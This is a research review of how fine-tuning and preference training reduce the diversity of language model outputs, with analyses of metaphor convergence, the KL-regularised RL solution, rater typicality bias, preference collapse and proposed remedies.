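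Fine-tuning can introduce a new answer, since the model learned the sandwich metaphor after five to seven copies. But that many copies is a lot in a dataset of about 1,000 examples, and aligned models converge on many answers that probably never appear in their fine-tuning data.

In a version of the experiment that updated all of the model's weights, adding the food metaphors also reduced the share of the favourite vehicle on all five topics. For nostalgia, the share of "photograph" fell from 79% to 32%. Chance differences between training runs could explain part of the drop. The result suggests that a few unusual examples can weaken a preference without replacing it. Fortier and colleagues' suggestion that diversifying fine-tuning data may not directly solve the problem doesn't account for this effect.

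The most direct test used base models with no fine-tuning. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 8B produced varied vehicles (the things time is compared to), including a rubber band and a worm. The researchers then put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same opening. The table shows the most common vehicle in each base model's answers to this assistant-style prompt.

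| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

A base model can evidently be very repetitive about time, but much less so about nostalgia or hope. The prompt also matters a great deal. In a further test, when the prompt gave three well-known metaphors as examples, 82% of answers about time compared it to a river. With three less conventional examples, only 27% did, and most of the remaining answers were spread over 26 other metaphors.

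The clichés could come from pretraining even though the checkpoint comparisons show large losses of variety. A base model continues whatever kind of text the prompt resembles, so its answers can be varied in one context and clichéd in another. Post-training makes it write like an assistant by default, which is apparently one of the contexts where it was already clichéd, so users would see the clichés more often.

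Alignment may have influenced even these base models, however, since their training text can include assistant-style writing. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have needed less prompting to converge because its training text contained more of this writing. Prompting a base model with "Sure! Happy to help." may therefore lead it to imitate earlier aligned models, in which case some of the sameness came from alignment through the training text. Repeating the test on base models trained only on text from before chatbots would help to settle this.

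Post-training also seems to influence which cliché a model favours. The Olmo 3 7B base model tended to compare time to a thief, but the paper's sample answers from the fine-tuned versions all compare it to a river. The prompts differed, so this is only suggestive. Fortier and colleagues also found that the most common metaphor sometimes changed between the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1. In their preliminary analysis, frequency in the pretraining text alone could not predict which metaphor a model converges on, so the origin of these preferences is still unclear.

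The study doesn't estimate what share of the sameness post-training adds, and its figures can't be used to calculate that share because the base and aligned models answered different prompts. The experiments on base models and fine-tuning data are also limited to metaphors on five topics. They are good evidence that some convergence precedes alignment, but not that most of it does.

### The same answers from different developers

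Different models often settle on the same answers, whereas one might expect their answers to differ if each developer's alignment process narrowed its models independently. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, though this is less surprising because Alibaba makes both.

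Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the answers that 43 open-weight models in Jiang and colleagues' study gave when asked for a metaphor involving time. A river appeared in 90.2% of them. The original study had described a second, smaller cluster around weaving, but weaving appeared in only 3.3%. Time is also an unusually uniform topic. When Schaeffer and colleagues sampled answers on twelve topics themselves, answers from the same model were most alike for time.

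Similar outputs from different developers' models suggest a common cause. Pretraining is an obvious candidate because developers use much of the same web text, but they may also share post-training data or train on the outputs of each other's models. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, for example, included text from GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek models, so any resemblance between Olmo 3 and those models could have come from post-training. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic text as possible explanations, without choosing between them.

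*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 13 languages and added the human comparison that the earlier study lacked. The researchers took 390 prompts, 30 in each language, from a public dataset in which about three volunteers had answered each one, and sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models. The average similarity among one model's answers was 0.857, compared with 0.657 among the human answers to the same prompts.

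Like the car example, this compares one model asked repeatedly with several people asked once each, because the dataset has no repeated answers from the same person. Davey and colleagues say this difference affects the size of the gap but not its direction. That is true when comparing one model with a group of people, but not necessarily when comparing one model with one person.

They therefore also compared the similarity between different models' answers with the similarity between different people's. Two models' answers had an average similarity of 0.750, which reduced the gap from 0.200 to 0.093. Models' answers were still more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages, and 245 of the 253 pairs of models gave answers more alike than those of two people.

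The smaller, between-model gap is more relevant to sameness across developers, but Davey and colleagues tested it less thoroughly. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585, and longer answers to the same question may look more alike because they cover more of the same material. To check whether length explained the within-model gap, the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters. They also tried other embedding models and a measure of overlapping character sequences, and the gap remained each time. They reported the between-model comparison with only one embedding model and no length limit.

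All 23 models had received instruction training, so the study cannot show how much of the effect came from pretraining and how much from alignment. The gap between a model and people tended to be larger in languages the model was better at translating into, though Davey and colleagues don't claim that competence causes uniformity. Basque, one of the languages the models handled worst, had the smallest within-model gap, and it was the only language in which two people's answers were more alike than two models'. For the smallest models, the apparent variety in languages such as Basque and Japanese came from incoherent text.

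### Is the base model's variety worth having?

Incoherence can also make a base model look varied. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, gave open-ended requests from real users to the base and aligned versions of Llama-3-8B. They sampled ten answers to each request, grouped them by meaning and scored their quality with a separate reward model.

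| Version | Distinct answers out of ten | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Aligned | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model was 3.15 times as diverse, and the aligned model's quality score was 5.95 times as high. The quality ratio means less than it appears to because it depends on where the reward scale puts its zero. Adding 10 to both scores would reduce the ratio to about 1.6 without changing the difference. A base model also isn't trained to follow instructions, so it may score badly for continuing a request instead of answering it, even in fluent prose. Still, a score this low suggests that many of the 8.13 distinct answers would be of little use. Shypula and colleagues (2026), whom Fortier and colleagues cite, found that preference-trained models can come out ahead of base models once quality is taken into account.

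None of this shows that a model must give up variety to write well. To test whether the trade-off is unavoidable, Wang and colleagues had the base and aligned models write each answer together, with a simple program called a router choosing which model supplies each token. In the best-performing version, the aligned model supplies the next token whenever its most likely choice is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model supplies it if its confidence is low, meaning that its most likely token has a probability below a chosen threshold, and the aligned model supplies it if not.

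For example, suppose an answer about summer holidays has reached "You should visit". Many places could come next, so the base model's probabilities are spread out and it writes the destination. The words after that are more predictable, and the aligned model writes more of them. Raising the threshold gives the base model more of the text, while raising the temperature changes the probabilities for every word.

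If the trade-off between diversity and quality were unavoidable, the combined system could do no better than a single model with its temperature adjusted. Wang and colleagues plotted diversity against quality across a range of settings for each method, then averaged the area under the curve over many pairs of diversity and quality measures. The combined system scored 0.403, compared with 0.186 for the aligned model and 0.098 for the base model. The best competing method, in which an aligned model inserts occasional tokens into a base model's text, scored 0.261.

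On the NoveltyBench prompts, pairing a base model with an aligned one scored 0.474, while pairing two aligned models scored only 0.014. The choice of router had a fairly small effect, since switching at random still scored 0.451. But random switching mostly varied the wording, and it produced none of the best combinations of quality and diversity with diversity measured by semantic entropy.

Four expert raters also preferred the combined system to the aligned model. On NoveltyBench prompts, they judged its sets of answers more diverse 79% of the time and rated their quality 4.04 out of 5 on average, against 2.83 for the aligned model. Agreement among the raters about diversity was fairly low. The aligned model's reward score was 5.93 in this comparison, well below its 7.62 at default settings in the first experiment. The two experiments' prompts were not all the same, but the raters may have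 seen the aligned model at a setting that made its writing worse.

These results make it unlikely that the base model's extra variety is all noise, since some of it survives in answers that people rate highly, and the aligned model seldom produces it on its own. It is harder to judge how much of that variety the method recovers. On Jiang and colleagues' prompts, with a larger Llama model, 15% of the combined system's output fell below a similarity of 0.6, compared with 5% under ordinary top-p sampling, so most of the output was still fairly uniform. Setting the threshold to favour more diversity also made answers more likely to end too early. Because the method needs the base model, outsiders cannot use it with a model such as GPT-4o.

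## Why does preference training concentrate a model on few answers?

In most of the model lineages above, preference training removed some of the variety that remained after supervised fine-tuning. This happens partly because of what preference training maximises and partly because of how people rate answers.

### The objective and its solution

RLHF aims to raise a model's reward without letting it drift too far from a reference model, which is usually the same model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. For a given prompt, let Q(y) be the probability that the reference model gives the answer y, P(y) the probability that the trained model gives it, and R(y) its reward. Training looks for the P that maximises

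average of R − β × D(P, Q)

The first term is the average reward of the trained model's answers. D(P, Q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all answers of P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)). It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and large when the trained model often gives answers that were rare in the reference model. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how heavily to penalise this divergence.

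The problem has an exact solution:

P*(y) = Q(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's probability in the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Z is the sum of these products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for R(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β ln Z − β × D(P, P*). The first term does not depend on P, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when P equals P*, so no other P does better. DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

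Comparing two answers, a and b, removes Z:

P*(a) / P*(b) = Q(a) / Q(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

Suppose the reference model gives both answers equally often, and the reward for a is 0.1 higher. The table shows how strongly the ideal solution favours a.

| β | How many times likelier a is than b | Share of a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10^43 | almost exactly 100% |

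*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of β as 0.01 to 0.1, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as common. At these values, a slight difference in reward can make the model choose the higher-reward answer almost every time. But this depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

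If a and b have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio stays at Q(a)/Q(b), whatever the value of β. This often happens in reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0. If the reference model solves a problem by one correct method 99 times as often as by another, the ideal trained model does too, even if it solves the problem more often overall.

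### A target that is already narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue from these ratios that models lose diversity because training correctly solves the problem developers set. If so, more computing power and better optimisation would not help, because the correct solution concentrates on few answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing the reverse divergence, D(P, Q), with the forward divergence, D(Q, P), does not necessarily preserve variety when training maximises reward. Some researchers had hoped it would, because the forward divergence heavily penalises a trained model that stops giving answers the reference model gives. With the forward divergence, the ideal solution is β × Q(y) / (Λ − R(y)), where the constant Λ is greater than the highest reward and is set so that the probabilities sum to one. In the example above, with β = 0.001, this gives answer b a probability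 of about 0.5%, which is far higher than under the reverse divergence but still low enough that a user would rarely see it. When two answers have equal rewards, the forward divergence also keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model.

None of this is collapse if the term means that some answers become impossible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the reverse-divergence solution never gives zero probability to an answer that the reference model could give, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Both claims are correct under that definition, but someone who samples ten times will almost certainly not see an answer with a probability of one in a million.

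GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. This was usually 1, which the model was already more likely to give beforehand.

The formula explains why training didn't correct the preference for 1, but not why some runs apparently settled on 2. The ideal solution keeps the original ratio between the two numbers, so those runs must have moved away from it, possibly by chance. When both numbers earn the same reward and β is small, every mixture of them scores almost equally well, so little pulls a model back if its early samples happen to favour one number.

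*ECHO* (2026) describes another failure that the ideal solution does not predict. Methods such as DPO compare a chosen answer with a rejected one, so a change that affects both alike has little effect on the training loss. In experiments on 17 lineages of base models, *ECHO* traced collapses in generated text to a shift in the models' internal state that was common to chosen and rejected answers. The models could still rank answers correctly while the text they generated deteriorated. Penalising the shift prevented the collapse in training runs up to three times as long as the originals.

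### Rescaling the reward

To get a more varied target, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward of every answer that scores above a chosen threshold. They pick one of these good answers, z, usually the one that the reference model gives most often, and set the new reward of each good answer y to

R(z) + β × (ln Q(z) − ln Q(y))

Putting this into the formula for P* cancels Q(y), so every good answer becomes equally likely. Suppose three correct answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the reference model, and β is 0.1. The most common answer keeps its reward, while the others gain 0.051 and 0.092. These small bonuses make all three answers equally likely in the ideal solution.

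On the task with two numbers, many runs with this change produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' requests with a reward model, and compared their method with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. The last column of the table gives scores from a reward model that they did not use in training.

| Training | Distinct answers | Embedding diversity | Separate reward |
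|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| Rescaled, reverse divergence | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| Rescaled, forward divergence | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The forward version did best on distinct answers and on quality, but neither version restored the lost embedding diversity. The standard error on each count of distinct answers was about 0.25, so the reverse version's small gain could be due to chance.

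The ordinary algorithms barely reduced the number of distinct answers here, though the theory might suggest a much larger drop. Real training usually stops well before it reaches the ideal solution, and GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory mainly describes that solution. The formula is therefore better evidence of which direction training moves a model than of how far.

The remedy also equalises the probabilities of individual texts, and two texts may express the same idea. This could explain one of the same study's results for models that design drug molecules. On one of the two tasks, rescaling raised the average number of different high-reward molecules from 6,569 to 6,834. A broader measure of structural variety went from 67 to 59, but it varied too much between runs to show a clear difference.

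### A preference for familiar text

The rewards themselves may favour common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also proposes a prompting method to recover variety, argue that people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text. They point to findings in psychology that people like things they have seen before and find easily processed statements more believable. They call this typicality bias and model the reward as

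R(y) = U(y) + α ln Q(y)

Here U(y) is how useful the answer really is, and α is the strength of the bias. The logarithm of Q(y) is a proxy for familiarity, because a model trained to predict text gives higher probability to typical writing. The full version also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

Substituting this reward into the solution gives exp(α ln Q(y)/β), which is Q(y) raised to the power α/β. Combined with the Q(y) already in the formula, this becomes

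P*(y) = Q(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(U(y)/β) / Z

with a new value of Z. If several answers are equally useful, the factor containing U is the same for all of them, and only the power matters. Any positive α makes it greater than one, which increases the share of answers that were already common.

Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is four times β, so the power is five. Raising the probabilities to the fifth power and rescaling them to sum to one gives about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 1.4, even though the raters found the jokes equally funny. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 would have the same effect if it applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

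The derivation is correct, but it uses the same model to measure familiarity and to serve as the reference for training. In practice, the reference is usually a fine-tuned model, while Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured familiarity with base models. If the two differ, the formula raises the base model's probabilities to the power α/β and leaves the reference model's unchanged. The bias still favours familiar text, but it no longer simply sharpens the reference model's distribution.

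The researchers tested for this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in probability to one above it raised an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

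This is good evidence that raters favour more probable text, but weaker evidence that they favour it because it is familiar. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or more fluent, which may make it both more probable and more helpful.

The size of the bias is also hard to convert into a loss of variety, because the estimate of α is based on log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula with β = 0.1 gives a power of 6.7. For a 100-token answer, however, the estimate should first be divided by 100, which gives a power of only about 1.06, or about 1.6 with β = 0.01. On this reading, typicality bias would strongly affect very short answers but have a much weaker effect on long ones, unless β is very small.

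Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran a simpler test on four more preference datasets, using five base models. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. They describe this as 4 to 12 points above chance, although their lowest results were less than 2 points above it. With 2,500 pairs per dataset, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest result is consistent with no bias. Most answers in these datasets had no separate correctness ratings, so the preferred answers may have been more probable because they were better. The preferences in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people.

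### One reward for people who disagree

A reward model usually gives each answer a single score, even when raters want different things. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the score then reflects an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how many ratings each group supplied. They also prove a lower limit on how badly the resulting model serves a given group. This limit rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive.

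In one experiment, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. A small model, GPT-2, learned to write positive reviews but not short ones. In another experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with conflicting tastes, and the researchers varied the share of users in each group. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

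| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Once the majority was twice as large, the reward model did slightly worse than a coin toss for the minority.

Reinforcement learning can then greatly amplify the majority's lead. Reward models typically follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 80% of raters prefer answer *a*, the odds are 4 to 1. Slocum and colleagues show that, when the reference model gives both answers equally often, the ideal solution raises these odds to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, they become 4^10 to 1, and the trained model gives answer *a* 99.9999% of the time. With β = 0.01, even a 51–49 split becomes about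 98–2. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this kind of effect preference collapse.

The same arithmetic applies to minor matters of taste. A slight overall preference for one character name could lead the model to choose that name almost every time. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, and both of the stories they print feature a Dr. Amelia and her father.

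Slocum and colleagues attribute this loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward instead, and argues that the penalty only opposes it. The algebra supports the second view, because without the penalty the best strategy is to give only the highest-reward answer. The penalty includes a bonus for variety, since −D(P, Q) equals the entropy of P plus the average of ln Q(y) over the trained model's answers. But β controls both parts, so a developer who lowers it to let the model move away from the reference also weakens the bonus for variety.

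Slocum and colleagues' remedy is to weight the two parts separately. If the weight on entropy is 1, the solution reproduces the 80–20 split among raters, adjusted for how common each answer was in the reference model. In practice, they got the best results with a smaller weight, because quality fell when they pushed variety too far. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset. Much of that disagreement may have been noise, which a majority vote helps to remove, and this is one possible reason for the drop in quality.

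Chakraborty and colleagues instead sort raters into groups, train a reward model for each group, and train the language model to raise the lowest group's score. In a test with two simulated groups, their model beat the untrained one 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A model trained with a single reward model, based on a ten-to-one split between the groups, won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. Their method helps minorities but may not increase variety, since the model could learn one compromise, such as a short and positive review, and give it every time.

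### Narrowing without a reward

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward and no β, so these mechanisms cannot directly explain the variety that models lose at that stage, including the 62% that Olmo 3 Think lost. Imitation of narrow examples is the better explanation, as the Olmo 3 comparison suggested.

Imitation can also make a model more varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two answers from the same model match, and compared this with how often two people's answers match. On three large opinion surveys, the rate for three of the four models tested was 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. After enough fine-tuning on the survey responses, the ratio for all four was close to 1. On programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, some models started out more varied than people, and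 fine-tuning brought them closer to the human level. They also prove that a model that predicts its training source well enough must be about as varied as that source.

If the training data is narrow, a model that learns it well becomes narrow too. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested this by changing the data directly, which the Olmo 3 comparison had not done. They fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics, and found that models trained on more varied sets wrote more varied stories. On ordinary instruction data, models that fitted the examples more closely were less varied, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

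A specific cliché can also come from the data. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring use of a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Springer and colleagues' remedy separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it. During pretraining, they put short tags before each passage to describe features such as its topic, setting and characters, so the model learns to predict a wide range of tags. During fine-tuning, they also tag the example answers, but train the model only on the answers. The model therefore learns to write good responses to suit given tags without learning which tags the fine-tuning data favoured. When it receives a prompt, it writes its own tags first and then an answer to match. One model trained this way wrote tags for Baghdad and a character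 called Mir Hussein before its story, while a model with standard fine-tuning began with a girl called Alice who had "a heart as vast as the ocean".

The researchers trained models at three sizes and measured the entropy of features such as location, genre and main character across many stories.

| Parameters | Base model | Standard fine-tuning | With annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
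| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

The method recovered about 73% of the lost entropy in the smallest model, 56% in the middle one and 85% in the largest. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within about 1.5 points of standard fine-tuning. Both halves of the method seem necessary. In the 1-billion-parameter model, leaving the tags out of pretraining reduced the entropy from 7.67 to 7.06, and having the finished model answer without writing tags reduced it to 6.48.

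These results are strong evidence that much of the loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning is avoidable, at least for stories from small models. But the same Qwen model wrote the training tags and labelled the finished stories, so the measure may be biased towards the kinds of variety the tags describe. Developers would also have to repeat pretraining to use the method. Springer and colleagues did not follow it with preference training, so it is unclear whether that stage would remove the recovered variety.

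Preferences can still affect supervised fine-tuning through the choice of examples, as they did with text-davinci-002. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on answers selected for high reward approximates the same kind of target as reinforcement learning. Examples written by preference-trained models, like some in Olmo 3 Instruct's data, can also pass on those models' narrow range of answers.

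## Do aligned models show as wide a range of concepts and judgements as people?

Social scientists who use language models in place of people in surveys and psychology experiments need the models' answers to vary as people's do, for example in what they associate with a word or what they consider fair.

### Near-unanimous answers to survey questions

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, gave GPT-3.5 the questions from 14 psychology studies that the Many Labs 2 replication project had run with thousands of people. They used text-davinci-003, the RLHF-trained model from the Conjecture post described above, and ran each study about 1,000 times at temperature 1. In six of the studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question on which people had disagreed. Park and colleagues call this the "correct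 answer" effect, because the model answered questions of taste and morality as if they had one correct answer.

The table compares some of these answers with those of the people in Many Labs 2. The last column shows what happened when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

| Answer | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rather have a film star's kiss than $50 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
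| Would rather have a 1% chance of the kiss than a 1% chance of the $50 | 47% | 100% | 54% |
| Would go to a distant shop for a discount on a cheap item | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people is impermissible | 83% | 100% | over 99% |
| Identifies as conservative | 23% | 99.6% | 0% |

On political identity, the model almost always chose whichever option came last, so its near-unanimous answer doesn't reflect a political view. But when the researchers reversed the order of the options, six of the nine near-unanimous answers they retested still appeared in at least 90% of runs. When each prompt described a person with randomly chosen characteristics, such as age and religion, the model still judged pushing the man impermissible in all 982 runs.

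Park and colleagues did not test a base model, so their results cannot show whether alignment caused the uniformity. They suggest the training data and later fine-tuning as possible causes, without choosing between them. Like the car example, their study also has the problem of comparing a single model with many people.

### Individuals and populations

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) addressed both problems in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. They compared models with and without preference training, and measured how much each simulated individual's answers varied and how much individuals differed from one another.

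The distinction between within-model and between-model diversity also applies to simulated people. Suppose people name the colour they associate with "obligation", and half the answers are red and half blue. There might be two camps, one that always says red and one that always says blue, or everyone might choose at random each time. Asking each person twice distinguishes the two cases, because people in the camps would repeat their answers, while about half of those choosing at random would switch.

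To simulate different individuals, the researchers put a different short text before the question for each one. Some texts were personas that gave a race, gender, home town, age and occupation. Others were unrelated Wikipedia sentences, either intact or with the words shuffled, to test whether any distraction would work as well as a persona. In separate tests, the researchers left out these texts and raised the temperature to 1.5 or 2.0.

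Raising the temperature makes every simulated individual more random but cannot create underlying differences between them. Without the added text, they all receive the same prompt and so have the same output probabilities. The tests with different prompts are more informative.

In the first task, 150 simulated individuals each gave two colours for each of 199 words, as six-digit colour codes. In an earlier experiment, people had done the same by clicking on one of 88 colour chips. An individual's internal distance is the difference between their two colours for a word, and the population distance is the average difference between the colours that different individuals chose. Both use a colour space in which numerical distance approximates how different two colours look. The diversity score for a word is the average over all individuals of

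|internal distance − population distance| / √2

If someone's two colours are 10 units apart and the population distance is 40, that person contributes about 21. The average score for people was 15.8. Their internal distances were generally smaller than the population distances, as we would expect if people differ from one another in lasting ways.

As printed, however, the formula doesn't always distinguish the two kinds of population. Suppose red and blue are 100 units apart. In the population with two camps, every internal distance is 0 and the population distance is about 50, so the score is about 35. Among the undecided people, each internal distance is either 0 or 100. Both are about 50 away from the population distance, so the score is again about 35. A model could therefore score lower because its answers are less random, even if its simulated individuals are no more alike. Murthy and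 colleagues also plotted internal against population distances, and the two were nearly equal for the models, which is better evidence that the simulated individuals were much the same.

The second task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The questions covered ten animals and ten American politicians, and compared each with every pair of the other nine in its category. The researchers then grouped individuals who judged a word in similar ways, using a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process. This model does not require the number of groups to be set in advance, and it estimates the probability that a population has more than one concept of the word. For people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

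### What preference training changed

The study used five pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers dropped any model that gave too many invalid answers, which left some pairs incomplete.

| Comparison model | Preference-trained model | Tasks with results for both |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral | colour and similarity |
| OpenChat | Starling | colour and similarity |
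| Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma | colour and similarity |
| Tulu 2 | Tulu 2 DPO | similarity |
| Llama 2 (base) | Llama 2 Chat | neither |

Llama 2 was the only base model, and neither task's results include it. The results can therefore show the effect of adding preference training to fine-tuning, but not how much variety post-training removes overall. Even the effect of preference training is hard to isolate, because OpenChat had already had some reinforcement learning, and in some pairs the two models were fine-tuned separately from the same base model.

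No model came close to the human score on colours. On average, preference training lowered the score by about 0.5, which was statistically significant but small compared with the human score of 15.8, so most of the gap between these models and people on this task must have some other cause.

On the similarity task, preference training lowered the probability of more than one concept by about 0.08, a larger effect relative to the human figures of 0.43 and 0.69. The paper's abstract says no model reached human-like diversity, but its results section says a few models without preference training reached the human level on this task.

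The Gemma pair was the main exception to the finding that preference training reduces diversity. On colours, it was an exception only when the researchers changed the temperature, which may just reflect randomness. On similarity, it was an exception more generally, as were some other models at certain temperatures.

People's concepts of politicians vary more than their concepts of animals. The models also failed to reproduce this difference, and their scores for politicians were generally about the same as for animals, or slightly lower. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers may target political topics during alignment.

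The models' disagreements rarely formed consistent groups, so they were probably mostly random. Counting disagreements alone would therefore have been misleading. Two randomly chosen people agreed on the similarity judgements for a word about half the time, and two simulated individuals agreed about as often or less, which would make the models seem at least as diverse as people. The shuffled and unrelated sentences also raised the diversity scores more than personas did, as one might expect if the scores partly measure randomness.

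All the models were small, and the people were American or took part in research run from the United States. For the word "skin", some models gave a wider range of colours than the people, who mostly chose lighter tones. A model that matched these people more closely would therefore not always give more varied answers.

### Predicting what people do

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well the base and aligned models in 120 pairs predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds. In the bargaining game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round.

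Before each decision, the researchers gave a model the history of the game and recorded the probabilities it assigned to choices such as "accept" and "reject". They measured the correlation between these probabilities and people's choices. They also tested single-round games and choices between lotteries. The table shows the number of pairs in which each kind of model predicted better, excluding pairs in which neither model predicted well or either gave too little probability to valid choices.

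| Setting | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games of cooperation or coordination | 81 | 13 |
| Single-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Whether aligned or base models predict better seems to depend more on a game's history than on its rules. In the first round of bargaining, aligned models predicted better in 61 pairs and base models in 32, but from the second round onwards base models led by 82 to 4. Aligned models also led in the first round of negotiation and persuasion, though those leads could be due to chance.

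Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment makes models predict behaviour that people approve of or that theory recommends. In the single-round games, people's choices were fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Aligned models' predictions were closer to it than base models', with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28. In repeated games, people retaliate, bluff and reward past cooperation, so a model that predicts textbook behaviour will often be wrong.

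This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test whether people approve of the behaviour that aligned models predict. The researchers point out that single-round games are also common in training text, so aligned models may be better at reproducing textbook answers. Base models' lead does not seem to depend on the prompt format, since they also won about five times as often as aligned models when both received the same format.

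Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that base models matched human responses better than post-trained models across a much wider range of experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, in tasks that include recognising words, remembering items, making moral judgements and gambling. They measured how much probability Qwen, Llama and Olmo models gave to the responses people actually made. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison and had an advantage in every type of experiment.

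The differences were consistent but small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Newer base models predicted people better than older ones did, so the widening gap does not necessarily mean that aligned models got worse.

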